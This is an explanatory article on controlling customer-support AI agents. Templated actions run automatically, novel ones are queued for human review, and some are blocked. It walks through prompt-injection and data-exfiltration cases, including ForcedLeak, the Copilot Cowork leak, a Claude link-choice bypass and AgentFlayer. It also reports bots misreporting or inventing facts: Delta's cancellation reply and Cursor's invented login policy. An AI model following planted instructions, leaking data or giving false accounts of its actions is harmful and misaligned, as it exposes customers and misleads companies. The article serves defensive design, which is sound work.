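# Tiered autonomy for customer-facing AI agents: sending templated actions automatically and queuing novel ones for human review

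## What customer-facing agents do and how tiering governs them

Tiered autonomy is a way of controlling AI agents that deal with a company's customers. The company approves a set of routine actions and replies in advance, and the agent carries those out immediately. Anything else it proposes must wait for a member of staff to review it, except for a few kinds of action that are always blocked. This is a compromise, because stopping the agent from sending any messages would be safest but would also make it useless for customer support.

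A customer-facing agent is software built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible text. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up data, and replies or acts for the company. Anything it sends outside the company's systems is an outbound message. This includes emails and chat replies, as well as the links and images inside them, because these can make the recipient's device contact a server, and that contact can carry data.

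### From the customer's message to the reply

Companies rarely publish how their support agents work, so a test environment shows the parts more clearly. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, uses a language model as a customer service agent in a simulated setting. The model gets a written policy and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to read or change a database it cannot otherwise access. A simulated customer opens with a request, and the model can call tools at any point in the conversation. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents of this kind, the retail version has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which write to the database. Its 115 tasks are common customer requests, such as cancellations, returns and address changes.

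Suppose a customer writes that her mug arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Software gives the model her message, the earlier conversation and the refund policy. The model first outputs a tool call to look up her order. Ordinary code runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input, showing that she paid $18 by card for one mug, which was delivered four days ago. The policy allows refunds for damage within 30 days, so the model then outputs a second tool call to refund $18 to that card. After the payment system returns a confirmation, the model writes a reply saying that the refund is on its way, and the software sends it.

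The model only produces text. A tool call is text in an agreed format, and it has no effect until another program acts on it. Tiering depends on this separation, which allows a check after the model proposes an action and before the program carries it out.

### What the agent says and what it does

When an agent issues a refund and tells the customer about it, the refund and the message are separate events, and either can go wrong without the other. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which change something, and it classes sending an email as an action, along with updating a customer record. A single agent's tools can carry very different risks. The sample airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has one tool that reads a flight's status and another that cancels a reservation.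 Some companies grant these abilities in stages. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes the rental site Furnished Finder, whose assistant can start with general questions. The company is considering account lookups next, then changes such as updating a listing's calendar.

Delta Air Lines' AI Concierge seems to have misreported a cancellation to a passenger in August 2026. Colleen McCarthy had used miles to book a round trip between New York and Los Angeles, and wanted to cancel the outbound flight but keep the flight home. The AI Concierge replied that it had done exactly that. But the refund confirmation lists both flights and returns all 32,400 miles, according to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a travel blog post that relies on the records she put online. The blog's theory, which is a guess, is that Delta's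 systems cancelled the whole ticket while the model described what she had asked for. A reviewer who saw only the reply would have found nothing wrong with it, so a control on wording alone would have missed the error.

A reply alone can also commit the company, so even a bot with no tools needs controls. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* considers a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer that the company will waive a fee. Even if the bot had no authority to waive the fee and its answer doesn't change the contract, the customer may have reasonably relied on it, and the company may have to investigate and put right the harm. Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's mistaken promise of a bereavement discount, as Nover reports in *Keeping your promises*.

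### The three tiers

In a tiered system, the model can only propose actions. A gateway, which is ordinary software between the model and the outside world, assigns each proposal a tier and is the only part of the system that can send actions.

The gateway works from a catalogue of templates, which are pre-approved actions or replies. Each template has fixed wording or a fixed operation, some blanks called slots, and conditions under which it may run. The contents of the slots come from a trusted record or a restricted set of values. A refund template might have slots for the order number and the amount, both taken from the order record, and might apply only to damaged goods that cost less than $50 and arrived within the last 30 days.

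The cracked mug meets all of those conditions, so the refund is a known action. It goes to the automatic tier and runs at once. If the mug had cost $80, the proposal would match the template but not meet its conditions, so it would be a novel action. A proposal that matches no template is also novel, such as an offer to pay for the carpet that the leaking mug stained. Novel actions go to the review tier, where each one waits in a review queue until a person approves, edits or rejects it. The blocked tier is for actions that should never run, such as sending one customer's home address to another, and reviewers cannot approve them.

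OpenAI's guide sorts actions mainly by danger. According to the summary in Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, safeguards assess a tool's risk before it runs, and people step in for high-risk actions or when the agent keeps failing. A template's conditions can also limit risk, as the $50 ceiling does, but tiering also depends on whether anyone at the company has considered this kind of case before. A novel action has to wait even if it isn't dangerous, such as a mild, polite answer to a question nobody foresaw. The way Cursor got into trouble shows why this caution is warranted.

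### Prompt injection

The tiers also limit prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Language models are prone to this because the company's policy, the customer's message and the looked-up records all reach the model as text. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they will.

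Suppose a seller on a shopping site adds a line to a product description telling AI support agents to email the buyer's order history to a certain address. When a shopper asks about the product, the agent looks it up and reads the seller's line along with the rest of the description. If the agent complies, it sends private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

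A gateway limits the damage a fooled model can do, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. A sensible catalogue has no template for emailing order histories to strangers, so the gateway assigns that proposal to the review tier or the blocked tier. An attacker can still steer the model towards an existing template, such as a small refund for a mug that never broke, or hope that a tired reviewer approves the draft.

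### From canned replies to agents that send

Templates are much older than language models. Support staff have long pasted canned replies into emails, and scripted chatbots followed decision trees, in which a menu choice or a recognised phrase triggers a prewritten answer. Some of those scripts are still in use. In early 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, talked to shoppers about its mother. Olive runs on a language model, but University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) traces the remarks to scripts several years old, based on a company spokesperson's comments. When a customer typed something resembling a birthdate, an old decision tree probably supplied a matching "fun fact". Templates need conditions for when they are sent, because fixed wording doesn't ensure that a reply suits the situation.

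In another arrangement, a person handles the conversation with help from a model. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) describes one version in which the model offers staff a few options and another in which it prepares a full draft for them to read, adjust and approve. Companies still work this way. Advisers at L'Oréal once clicked through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code and now type a prompt instead, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

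Then companies let the software answer customers directly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* describes a test in which the reviewer bought something through the payments company to question its bot, which always answered within 20 seconds. The first beta version of Delta's Concierge mostly answered questions, but in 2026 it became able to cancel trips. View from the Wing reported that it had reached 5% of the app's users in June of that year and that Delta planned to extend it to all of them in July.

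Meincke and Terwiesch think that chatbots with no human oversight are rare and probably undesirable. In one design they describe, a person approves each answer before the customer sees it, while in another the bot answers alone and managers audit the conversations afterwards. They add that a company might use different designs for different types of request. Tiered autonomy is one such mix, in which people approve novel actions beforehand and audit templated ones later.

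### Cursor and DPD

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists some familiar ways customer service agents fail: giving incorrect information, violating policy, failing to complete transactions and misunderstanding what the customer wants. Any of these can produce a wrong send, a message or action that should not have reached the customer. For example, Cursor's bot gave out incorrect information, and DPD's broke a rule.

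Cursor is an AI-powered code editor made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, some of its users noticed that switching between devices logged them out, and they wrote to support. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the reply was an email from "Sam", a bot, calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist. Several customers received the false notice, according to the opening of a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Users posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed.

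Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote in a note that Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes from The Register. The company had recently changed how it secured sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. The eventual explanation was a timing bug on slow connections. Truell also said Cursor used AI-assisted responses as the "first filter" for support email and now labelled them as such.

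When the first emails arrived, Cursor had not yet worked out what was wrong, so no correct prewritten answer could have existed. The question was novel, and the bot answered it automatically. A gateway with a well-drawn catalogue would have held the draft. The reviewer could have caught the error without diagnosing the bug, because the draft cited a policy the company did not have. Several such drafts in one queue would also have been a decent early warning of a fault.

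In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the parcel firm DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. It could neither help nor connect him with a person, and he began to play with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that the chatbot wrote him a poem about its own uselessness. It also said it wasn't allowed to swear, then swore when he asked it to. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. The bot seemed to be back online by the following Monday.

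Beauchamp got the chatbot to swear just by asking, without any planted text, which suggests that the rule against swearing existed only as an instruction to the model. A gateway would have had no template for a poem about the worst delivery firm in the world. It would also have let DPD hold back free-form replies while still sending templated tracking answers, which would have been better than switching the AI off. Tracking is among the most routine requests a courier gets, and Beauchamp wrote that he was no closer to finding his parcel.

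### The running example

Neither case shows how much work review takes on an ordinary day, so the example below uses a hypothetical online retailer whose agent handles every incoming request. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to multiply, and none come from any company's data.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Requests | 6,000 a day, spread over ten hours |
| Templates | 40 |
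| Coverage (the share of requests that the templates can handle) | 75% |
| Time per review | 3 minutes |
| Templated sends that are wrong | 0.5% |
| Novel drafts that are wrong before review | 8% |
| Average harm per wrong send | $80 |
| Cost of review and delay together | $2 per reviewed item |

For simplicity, this example assumes that each request leads to one proposed action and that the blocked tier stays empty. The automatic tier then handles 4,500 requests a day and the review tier handles 1,500, or 150 an hour. At three minutes each, the reviews take 75 hours of work a day. About 22 or 23 of the templated sends will be wrong, and 120 of the novel drafts will be wrong when they reach reviewers.

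The two groups warrant different treatment because they differ in expected harm per item. A templated send has an expected harm of 40 cents (0.5% of $80), so a $2 review would lose money even if reviewers caught every error. A novel draft has an expected harm of $6.40 (8% of $80), so a $2 review can save more than it costs, depending on the catch rate, which is the share of bad proposals that reviewers stop or correct.

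## Choosing whether to block, restrict or review outbound messages

The retailer's error rates cover only accidental mistakes. Attackers look for the most damaging message an agent could send, and they can keep trying until an attempt works. A company therefore has to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and decide what its agent should be able to send before writing any templates.

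### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that are dangerous in combination: accessing private data, reading untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and communicating externally. The seller who hid an instruction in a product description relied on all three. Removing any one would have stopped the theft, because there would have been no private data to steal, no hidden instruction to follow, or no way to send the data out.

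Many vendors instead sell filters that try to detect malicious instructions, and they typically claim to catch about 95% of attacks. Willison distrusts these filters because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* (2025), he calls even 99% a failing grade and argues that only removing one of the three abilities reliably prevents this kind of theft.

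Good evidence supports his pessimism about filters. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences and, unlike most earlier testers, adapted each attack after it failed. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the original papers on the majority of them had reported success rates near zero. In a competition with 500 participants, people got past all 12 defences.

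Newer models may resist these attacks better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts had succeeded against its latest models in tests run by an outside firm. The tests used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode that screens actions without asking the user each time. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack using a malicious software package that he doubts any version of the mode could stop. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at which an attacker who sent a thousand messages could expect about four successes. A programming agent also has a user who wants it to work properly, whereas a support bot takes messages from anyone.

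Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest ability to remove, because most agents stay useful without it. For example, an assistant that summarises documents does not need to contact strangers.

The retailer's support bot, by contrast, needs order records to refund a cracked mug, reads whatever customers type, and has to reply to them as part of the service. The company could remove the bot's access to private data and have it answer only general questions, such as how long delivery takes. The bot would then have little to leak, but it couldn't look up an order. Customers' messages will always be untrusted and the bot has to answer them, so the remaining option is to control where outbound messages go, what they contain and who approves them.

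### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published in October of that year, turns the trifecta into a rule for designers. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
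- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as cancelling an order. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that manages someone's inbox. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to forward the inbox's private contents to them. The designer could remove property A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The designer could also restrict C by letting the bot send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

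None of this applies directly to customer support, where the recipient is also the untrusted sender. Another of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private information. It asks for human confirmation before booking or paying for anything, and it opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources. If the traveller gives the confirmation, that protects her from a malicious website. A retailer can't let customers approve their own refunds, so it needs its own staff or software to check them.

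The review tier provides the human approval, but the automatic tier satisfies Meta's rule only if the gateway's check counts as reliable. Meta doesn't define "reliable", but for now it prefers traditional software guardrails and human approval, and it treats supervision by other AI systems as a topic for further research. A gateway that compares each proposal with fixed conditions is a traditional software guardrail. Using a second language model to judge whether a message looks safe would be supervision by another AI system, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

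The rule addresses only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes and hallucinations, or against misinformation in its replies. For example, Cursor's bot invented a login policy even though nobody had attacked it, and no private data leaked. Meta also warns that human approval fails when people confirm a warning without reading it, and that it would be disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks.

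Willison liked the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft, but he objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change state. He pointed out that this pair can do harm even without private data. Suppose the retailer runs a bot that holds no customer records but can issue discount codes. A customer could talk it into issuing thousands of them, and the company would lose money.

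Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B could then change things only where they don't matter, for example in an isolated test environment, so the discount bot has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". The clarification answers the objection, but the rule now depends on how a company interprets "sensitive", and a company that thinks only of personal data will apply it too loosely. It is safer to count any tool that can cost the company or a customer money as a sensitive system.

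### Links and images that send data

An agent without an email tool can still send data out. An image in an email or chat reply is often a web address, and the device that displays the message requests the picture from that address. If the model has written private data into the address, the request delivers that data to whoever runs the server, even if the reader doesn't click on anything. A link can send data the same way when someone opens it.

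Noma Security found a leak of this kind in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and named it ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), an outsider could hide instructions in the description field of a public sales enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it also followed the hidden instructions, looking up data on sales leads and putting it in the address of an image. Salesforce restricted the sites from which images could load, but one approved domain had expired and was for sale for as little as $5. The agent could therefore send data outside the company just by showing an answer to an employee.

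Salesforce recovered the domain, and in September 2025 it began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. In the chat inside Salesforce's web app, software replaces any other address with a placeholder, so the browser has no untrusted address to request, according to *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* by the security firm PromptArmor. PromptArmor adds that this doesn't protect the agent's other tools, which need defences such as human approval.

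Filtering the links in a chat window doesn't restrict whom an email tool can write to. To exploit a flaw disclosed in April 2026, researchers again planted instructions in an Agentforce enquiry form, but this time the agent returned the data by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Salesforce has since made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, a news site relaying a VentureBeat report.

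Human confirmation also has to cover the right messages. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, email and Teams chats. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a Teams message, but PromptArmor found that it sent messages to the user herself without approval. The researchers planted instructions in a file that the user gave the assistant. It then sent her a message containing images whose addresses included download links for her files. When she opened the message, the links went to the attacker, and they worked for anyone who had them. The attack worked in all five trials, and it also worked when the researchers explicitly selected Claude Opus 4.7, one of the more advanced models available at the time.

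In effect, Copilot Cowork had an automatic tier whose only condition was that the recipient was the user. This condition ignored the message's contents, which contacted someone else. It may have seemed harmless because the user already had access to the files. A support bot that checks only whether it is replying to the right customer has the same weakness.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks outbound routes across much of ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people with high security needs, such as executives. The blocking is deterministic, meaning fixed rules switch off certain features whatever the model outputs. ChatGPT can still browse the web, but it sees only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also restricts images in replies and turns off agent mode.

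This protection limits outbound data but doesn't stop malicious instructions from coming in. OpenAI acknowledges in its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that an instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, and that data could still escape through connected apps. For apps that can change something, OpenAI advises administrators to avoid enabling an action unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see its effect. A support bot can't meet that standard because its replies go to the customer, who may be the attacker.

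Deterministic rules can also miss a route that their designers didn't foresee. Anthropic's Claude chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned or a page it had already opened had linked to. This limit was meant to stop Claude from writing private data into an address. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had got around it with a website on which Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened. A support bot's list of approved sites should therefore leave out any site where a stranger can set up a page and watch who visits.

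### From sending nothing to sending reviewed free text

A company has several options between an agent that sends nothing and one that sends whatever the model writes, and it can combine most of them.

The strictest option is to let the agent sort and summarise requests for staff but never send anything. Customers can't receive a leak or an invented policy directly from the agent, though a bad summary may still mislead the employee who answers. As in ForcedLeak, data could also escape through the employee's screen unless the software removes images and outside links there too. Service would suffer badly, because staff at the retailer would have to write all 6,000 replies a day.

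If the agent writes drafts for staff to send, staff no longer have to compose each reply, but every customer still waits for a person. At three minutes each, reviewing the retailer's drafts would take 300 hours a day, compared with 75 under tiering. Review stops only the errors that reviewers notice. Reviewers should see drafts as plain text, because an image that loads in a preview can leak its data before anyone has approved the message.

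A third option is to let the agent reply at once, but only to the verified customer in the same conversation. The gateway fills in the recipient, so the model can't choose it. This would stop the attack by the seller with the hidden instruction, because the agent couldn't write to the seller's address. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise suggests that agents send email only to approved recipients. The customer has to have logged in or otherwise proved who she is, because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. The restriction doesn't prevent the agent from giving customers false information, as Cursor's bot did when they asked it a question. It also prevents the agent from writing to a courier about a lost parcel or to a friend who is due to receive a gift.

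The gateway can also remove any link or image that the company hasn't approved. This blocks the route used in the Copilot Cowork leak when combined with a fixed recipient, and it keeps links to fake login pages out of replies. Plain text still gets through, including a mistaken promise of a refund or a fraudster's phone number. Customers also lose some useful links, at least at first. When Salesforce introduced its list of trusted addresses, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. For parcel tracking, the retailer can approve the courier's site and have ordinary code build the link from the tracking number in the order record.

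Restricting the agent to templates controls the text as well. Security researchers call the strictest version of this the action-selector pattern. The agent can no longer invent a policy or write a poem criticizing the company, but it can still choose the wrong template, and a customer can still lie to get a refund that a template allows. The main drawback is limited coverage, because the retailer's staff would have to answer the 1,500 novel requests a day from scratch.

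If the company allows free text after review, the agent can again draft the answers in those 1,500 conversations. These customers wait longer than the others, and some bad drafts will get past the reviewers. The company should apply the restrictions on recipients and links to these drafts too, because a reviewer may not notice one wrong character in a web address when the reply is polite and otherwise accurate.

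The retailer combines the last four options. Every message, whether templated or reviewed, goes to the verified customer in the existing conversation and contains only approved links and images. Staff write to anyone else who needs to be contacted, such as a courier. This protects customers fairly well from outsiders, but it doesn't yet protect the retailer from a dishonest customer.

### Limiting the agent to the customer's own records

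Anyone can open a support chat, so the person who receives the reply may also be the attacker. Security researchers at Zenity Labs demonstrated this in 2025 by building a simplified replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and connecting it to customer records in Salesforce. Their *AgentFlayer* describes how the attacker first learned about the agent's tools, then told it to fetch customer records and send them back. According to Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the agent returned complete records and Microsoft patched the problem.

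Sending replies only to the person who wrote in would not have helped, because that person was the thief. Removing links would not have helped either, since the agent could put the records in the text of its reply. Zenity, which sells security software for such agents, points to the agent's permissions, because it accepted messages from anonymous users while having privileged access to data. This setup may not be rare. SecurityWeek reports that over 3,000 internet-facing Copilot Studio agents have been found, though they may not all have had access to customer records.

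The remedy is to limit what the agent can look up. The lookup tool should take the account number from the customer's login to the retailer's website, and the model should have no way to change it. If she asks about someone else's order, the model may well request it, but the tool checks who placed the order and returns nothing, so the model has no other customer's data to reveal even if it is fooled.

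Instructing the agent to discuss only the customer's own orders is a much weaker safeguard. The agent could still read the whole database, and a cleverly written message might get it to do so. A review queue isn't a good substitute either, because a reviewer who sees a delivery address in a draft may not realise that it belongs to another customer.

Even a customer's own file can contain things she shouldn't see, such as a fraud warning or the home address of someone who sent her a gift. The lookup tool should return only the fields needed for the request, and a sensible upper limit is what she can already see on her account page. Someone who had stolen her password would then learn nothing from the agent that the website wouldn't show. Some data need never reach the model. According to PromptArmor, Salesforce can replace names, card numbers and other sensitive details with placeholders before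 the model receives them. If the agent uses templates, software can insert a delivery address after the model has chosen one.

Each customer's conversation should also start without text from other customers' conversations. If the agent shares memory across customers, one customer could plant an instruction that affects the next, or the agent could repeat what an earlier customer said. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can alter an agent's behaviour over time by manipulating its memory.

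These limits inconvenience some honest people. A man who asks about an order on his wife's account will get nothing from the agent, even if she asked him to write. The retailer can send such requests to staff, who can check with the account holder. The agent also can't search other customers' complaints to see whether a mug has a known fault, but the retailer can provide a tool that returns only the number of complaints about each product.

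Limiting lookups and restricting the outbound channel lets the retailer estimate the worst that a fooled model could do. A dishonest customer could obtain only her own records, which she can already see, and an attacker who plants text in a product description would have no address or link for receiving data. Either might still get a misleading draft into the review queue. The customer could also collect a refund she isn't owed, up to the template's $50 limit.

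## Writing the catalogue of templated actions

A $50 ceiling limits each refund, but a dishonest customer could still claim one on every order. The rest of the template determines how often the agent can issue the refund, what evidence it needs and where it can send the money.

### A template in full

The retailer's template for late parcels refunds the delivery charge. Its details are invented, like the retailer's other figures.

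| Part | Late-parcel refund |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer says that an order arrived late and asks for money back |
| Operation | Refund the delivery charge |
| Fixed text | "We're sorry that order [order number] arrived late. We have refunded the delivery charge of [amount] to your original payment method." |
| Slots and their sources | Order number, from the list of the customer's own orders; amount, from the order record |
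| Permitted recipient | The original payment method for the money; the verified customer in the current conversation for the message |
| Preconditions | The courier's record shows delivery at least two days after the promised date; the order is less than 60 days old; the payment method still works |
| Limits | $30 per refund; one late-parcel refund per order; two per customer in 12 months |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
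| Owner | Deliveries manager |

For a late-delivery refund, the model decides only whether the trigger applies and which order the customer means. A customer could trick the model into proposing the refund, but she can't change the courier's record, and the refund won't run unless that record shows the parcel was late. A refund for a cracked mug is easier to abuse because no record shows whether the mug broke, so the retailer has to take the customer's word for it. Such templates need tighter limits on how often each customer can use them.

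Each slot accepts only one type of value, such as a sum of money. Ordinary code copies the amount from the order record. If the model supplied the amount instead, someone could trick it into writing $30 every time. When the delivery charge is more than $30, the proposal goes to the review tier. Paying $30 automatically would be simpler, but it would cover only part of the charge and make the fixed text misleading.

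Sending refunds only to the original payment method stops someone who has stolen a customer's password from sending the money to their own card. The limits cap the loss from any one account at $60 a year. The software sends the text only after the payment system confirms the refund, so the customer isn't told that a failed refund went through.

A template stops running on its expiry date unless its owner renews it. The owner is a job role rather than a named person, so the template still has an owner when somebody leaves. In finance, the law may also require a qualified person to approve certain messages before they are sent.

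### Letting the model only choose

This template is an example of the action-selector pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern and five other ways to build safer agents. The model reads the customer's message, picks one or more actions from a predefined list, and fills in any blanks. Ordinary code then carries out the actions and sends the result to the customer without returning it to the model. The seller's hidden instruction in a product description would therefore never reach the model.

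The paper calls such agents immune to prompt injection, which is true for text planted in the results. But the model still reads the customer's message, which can steer it towards any action on the list. The pattern also makes the agent less helpful. In the cracked-mug example, the model looked up the order before it proposed a refund. A strict action selector would propose the refund straight away and leave the checking to code. It couldn't check where a "missing" parcel was and tell the customer that a neighbour had it, unless somebody had written a template for that.

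The context-minimization pattern removes the customer's message before the model writes the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, including the discount instruction, and the model writes its answer from what remains. A template with fixed text doesn't need this step, which is more useful when the company wants the model to phrase an answer itself, for example by summarising assembly instructions.

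Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, says he is slightly confused by context minimization, but thinks it should work if the returned data can't contain any of the customer's original text. This condition is easy to break. In the paper's example of a medical chatbot, the model summarises a patient's symptoms before the software deletes the patient's message, and an injected instruction can survive in the summary. The paper's safest version of the chatbot replaces the summary with a form that has no open-ended text fields.

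Even a short text field may give an attacker enough room for an instruction. For a programming agent that reads untrusted documentation, the paper suggests limiting function names to 30 characters. Willison wonders whether a creative attacker could still cause harm with a name that reads like an order to delete files. A support template can avoid the problem by filling every slot from a record or a fixed list.

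### The furniture retailer case study

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these patterns to a furniture retailer's chatbot. It answers questions about things like opening hours and sofa dimensions, and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. For general questions, software finds relevant passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model.

The paper treats those documents as fairly safe because employees wrote them and the company could trace a malicious one. This assumes product reviews are left out. A badly built bot might also let one customer return another's order, but the retailer can prevent that by limiting what each customer's session can access.

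That leaves the customer's message as the main danger. An attacker might trick an honest customer into pasting a malicious instruction that makes the bot look up her data and leak it through a link or image. Or a customer might get the bot to say something embarrassing and post a screenshot, as Beauchamp did with DPD's bot. The paper concludes that the largest problem is keeping the bot on the subject of furniture, and it compares three designs.

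The most permissive design puts a topic classifier in front of an ordinary agent. If the classifier decides that a message isn't about furniture, the agent refuses to answer. This turns away a few legitimate questions but otherwise leaves the agent useful. The classifier is easy to get around because it makes one decision about the whole message, so a customer who asks about a sofa and requests a swearing poem in the same message may get both.

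With an action selector, the company lists the requests that an honest customer might make. Software compares each new message with the list and carries out the closest request if it is similar enough. The bot wrongly refuses any reasonable request that is unlike everything on the list. An attacker can still manipulate the comparison, but every request on the list is presumed safe to carry out.

The remaining design uses context minimization, so the model can summarise or format a result without seeing the customer's message. The paper doesn't rate this design's usefulness or security separately. The design should stop a customer from dictating the reply, but the reply can't address anything the cleaned-up request left out, such as a second question or a mention that the sofa was for a funeral.

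The paper analyzes these designs but doesn't test them. Its argument for the action selector depends on the listed requests being safe, which is doubtful if they include refunds that a customer can get by lying. The review tier solves the action selector's main weakness by sending unforeseen requests to a person instead of refusing them.

### How templates fail

A free-text blank lets back in the messages that the template was meant to exclude. In India, businesses must register templates for commercial text messages, and fraudsters put malicious links and callback numbers into the blanks of approved templates, according to a press release from the telecom regulator, TRAI (2025). In November 2025, TRAI (2025) directed phone companies to make sure that every blank has a label giving its content type, purpose and validation criteria, and to check links and callback numbers against a list of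 approved ones. Businesses had 60 days to update their existing templates, after which phone companies would reject messages that used the old ones, according to the news report *TRAI orders telcos to pre-tag variable SMS fields to curb fraud*.

Company records can contain free text too. A customer types her own first name when she opens an account, so a first-name slot could contain a web address. The retailer should limit the length and characters allowed in such a slot or leave it out.

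An accurate template can still be the wrong answer. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed support bot in which search software finds likely replies from a prewritten set and a language model chooses among them. In a diagnostic test on 309 past queries, the model picked the correct reply from up to 20 candidates about 81% of the time. The correct reply was missing from the candidates in about 5% of cases, so most errors came from the model choosing the wrong candidate. Replacing the model with GPT-4o made a difference of less than one percentage point, though neither model is among the strongest now available. In a review of live conversations after launch, the system was 89.5% accurate, compared with 79% for its predecessor.

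Some of those failures may have been needless questions or handoffs to staff rather than wrong sends. Even so, the retailer's assumed error rate of 0.5% is much lower, and it is realistic only if the preconditions stop most wrong choices and the system holds back requests it can't match confidently.

Templates go out of date as well. Suppose the retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, but the returns template still promises 30. The agent will repeat the old promise to everyone who asks, and the company may have to honour it. It is safer to store the number once, in a policy record that supplies both the text and the precondition. The record should also list every template that depends on it, so whoever changes the policy knows which owners to tell. The expiry date catches templates this process misses.

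Two templates that are harmless separately can cause problems together. A customer pays $45 for a lamp, including $12 for delivery. It arrives late, and the late-parcel template refunds the $12. She then reports that the lamp is broken, and the damaged-goods template refunds the full $45. Both refunds meet their templates' conditions, but she has received $57 for a $45 order. The remedy is a shared precondition that total refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid.

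Forty templates make 780 pairs, which is a lot to check by hand. Most pairs can't interfere. A reply about opening hours, for example, doesn't change anything. The retailer can list what each template changes, such as money, an address or an order's status, and examine the pairs that change the same thing. It should also examine pairs in which one template uses what the other changes. For example, a template that updates an email address is risky alongside one that sends password resets to that address.

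### WhatsApp's templates

Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, updated in September 2026, allows a business to open a conversation only with a template that Meta has approved. When a customer writes, the business can reply in free text for 24 hours, and each further message from the customer restarts the 24 hours. After that, the business can send only templates until the customer writes again. It also needs the customer's permission to contact them, and if it automates its replies, it must offer a prompt way to get further help, such as a transfer to a human agent.

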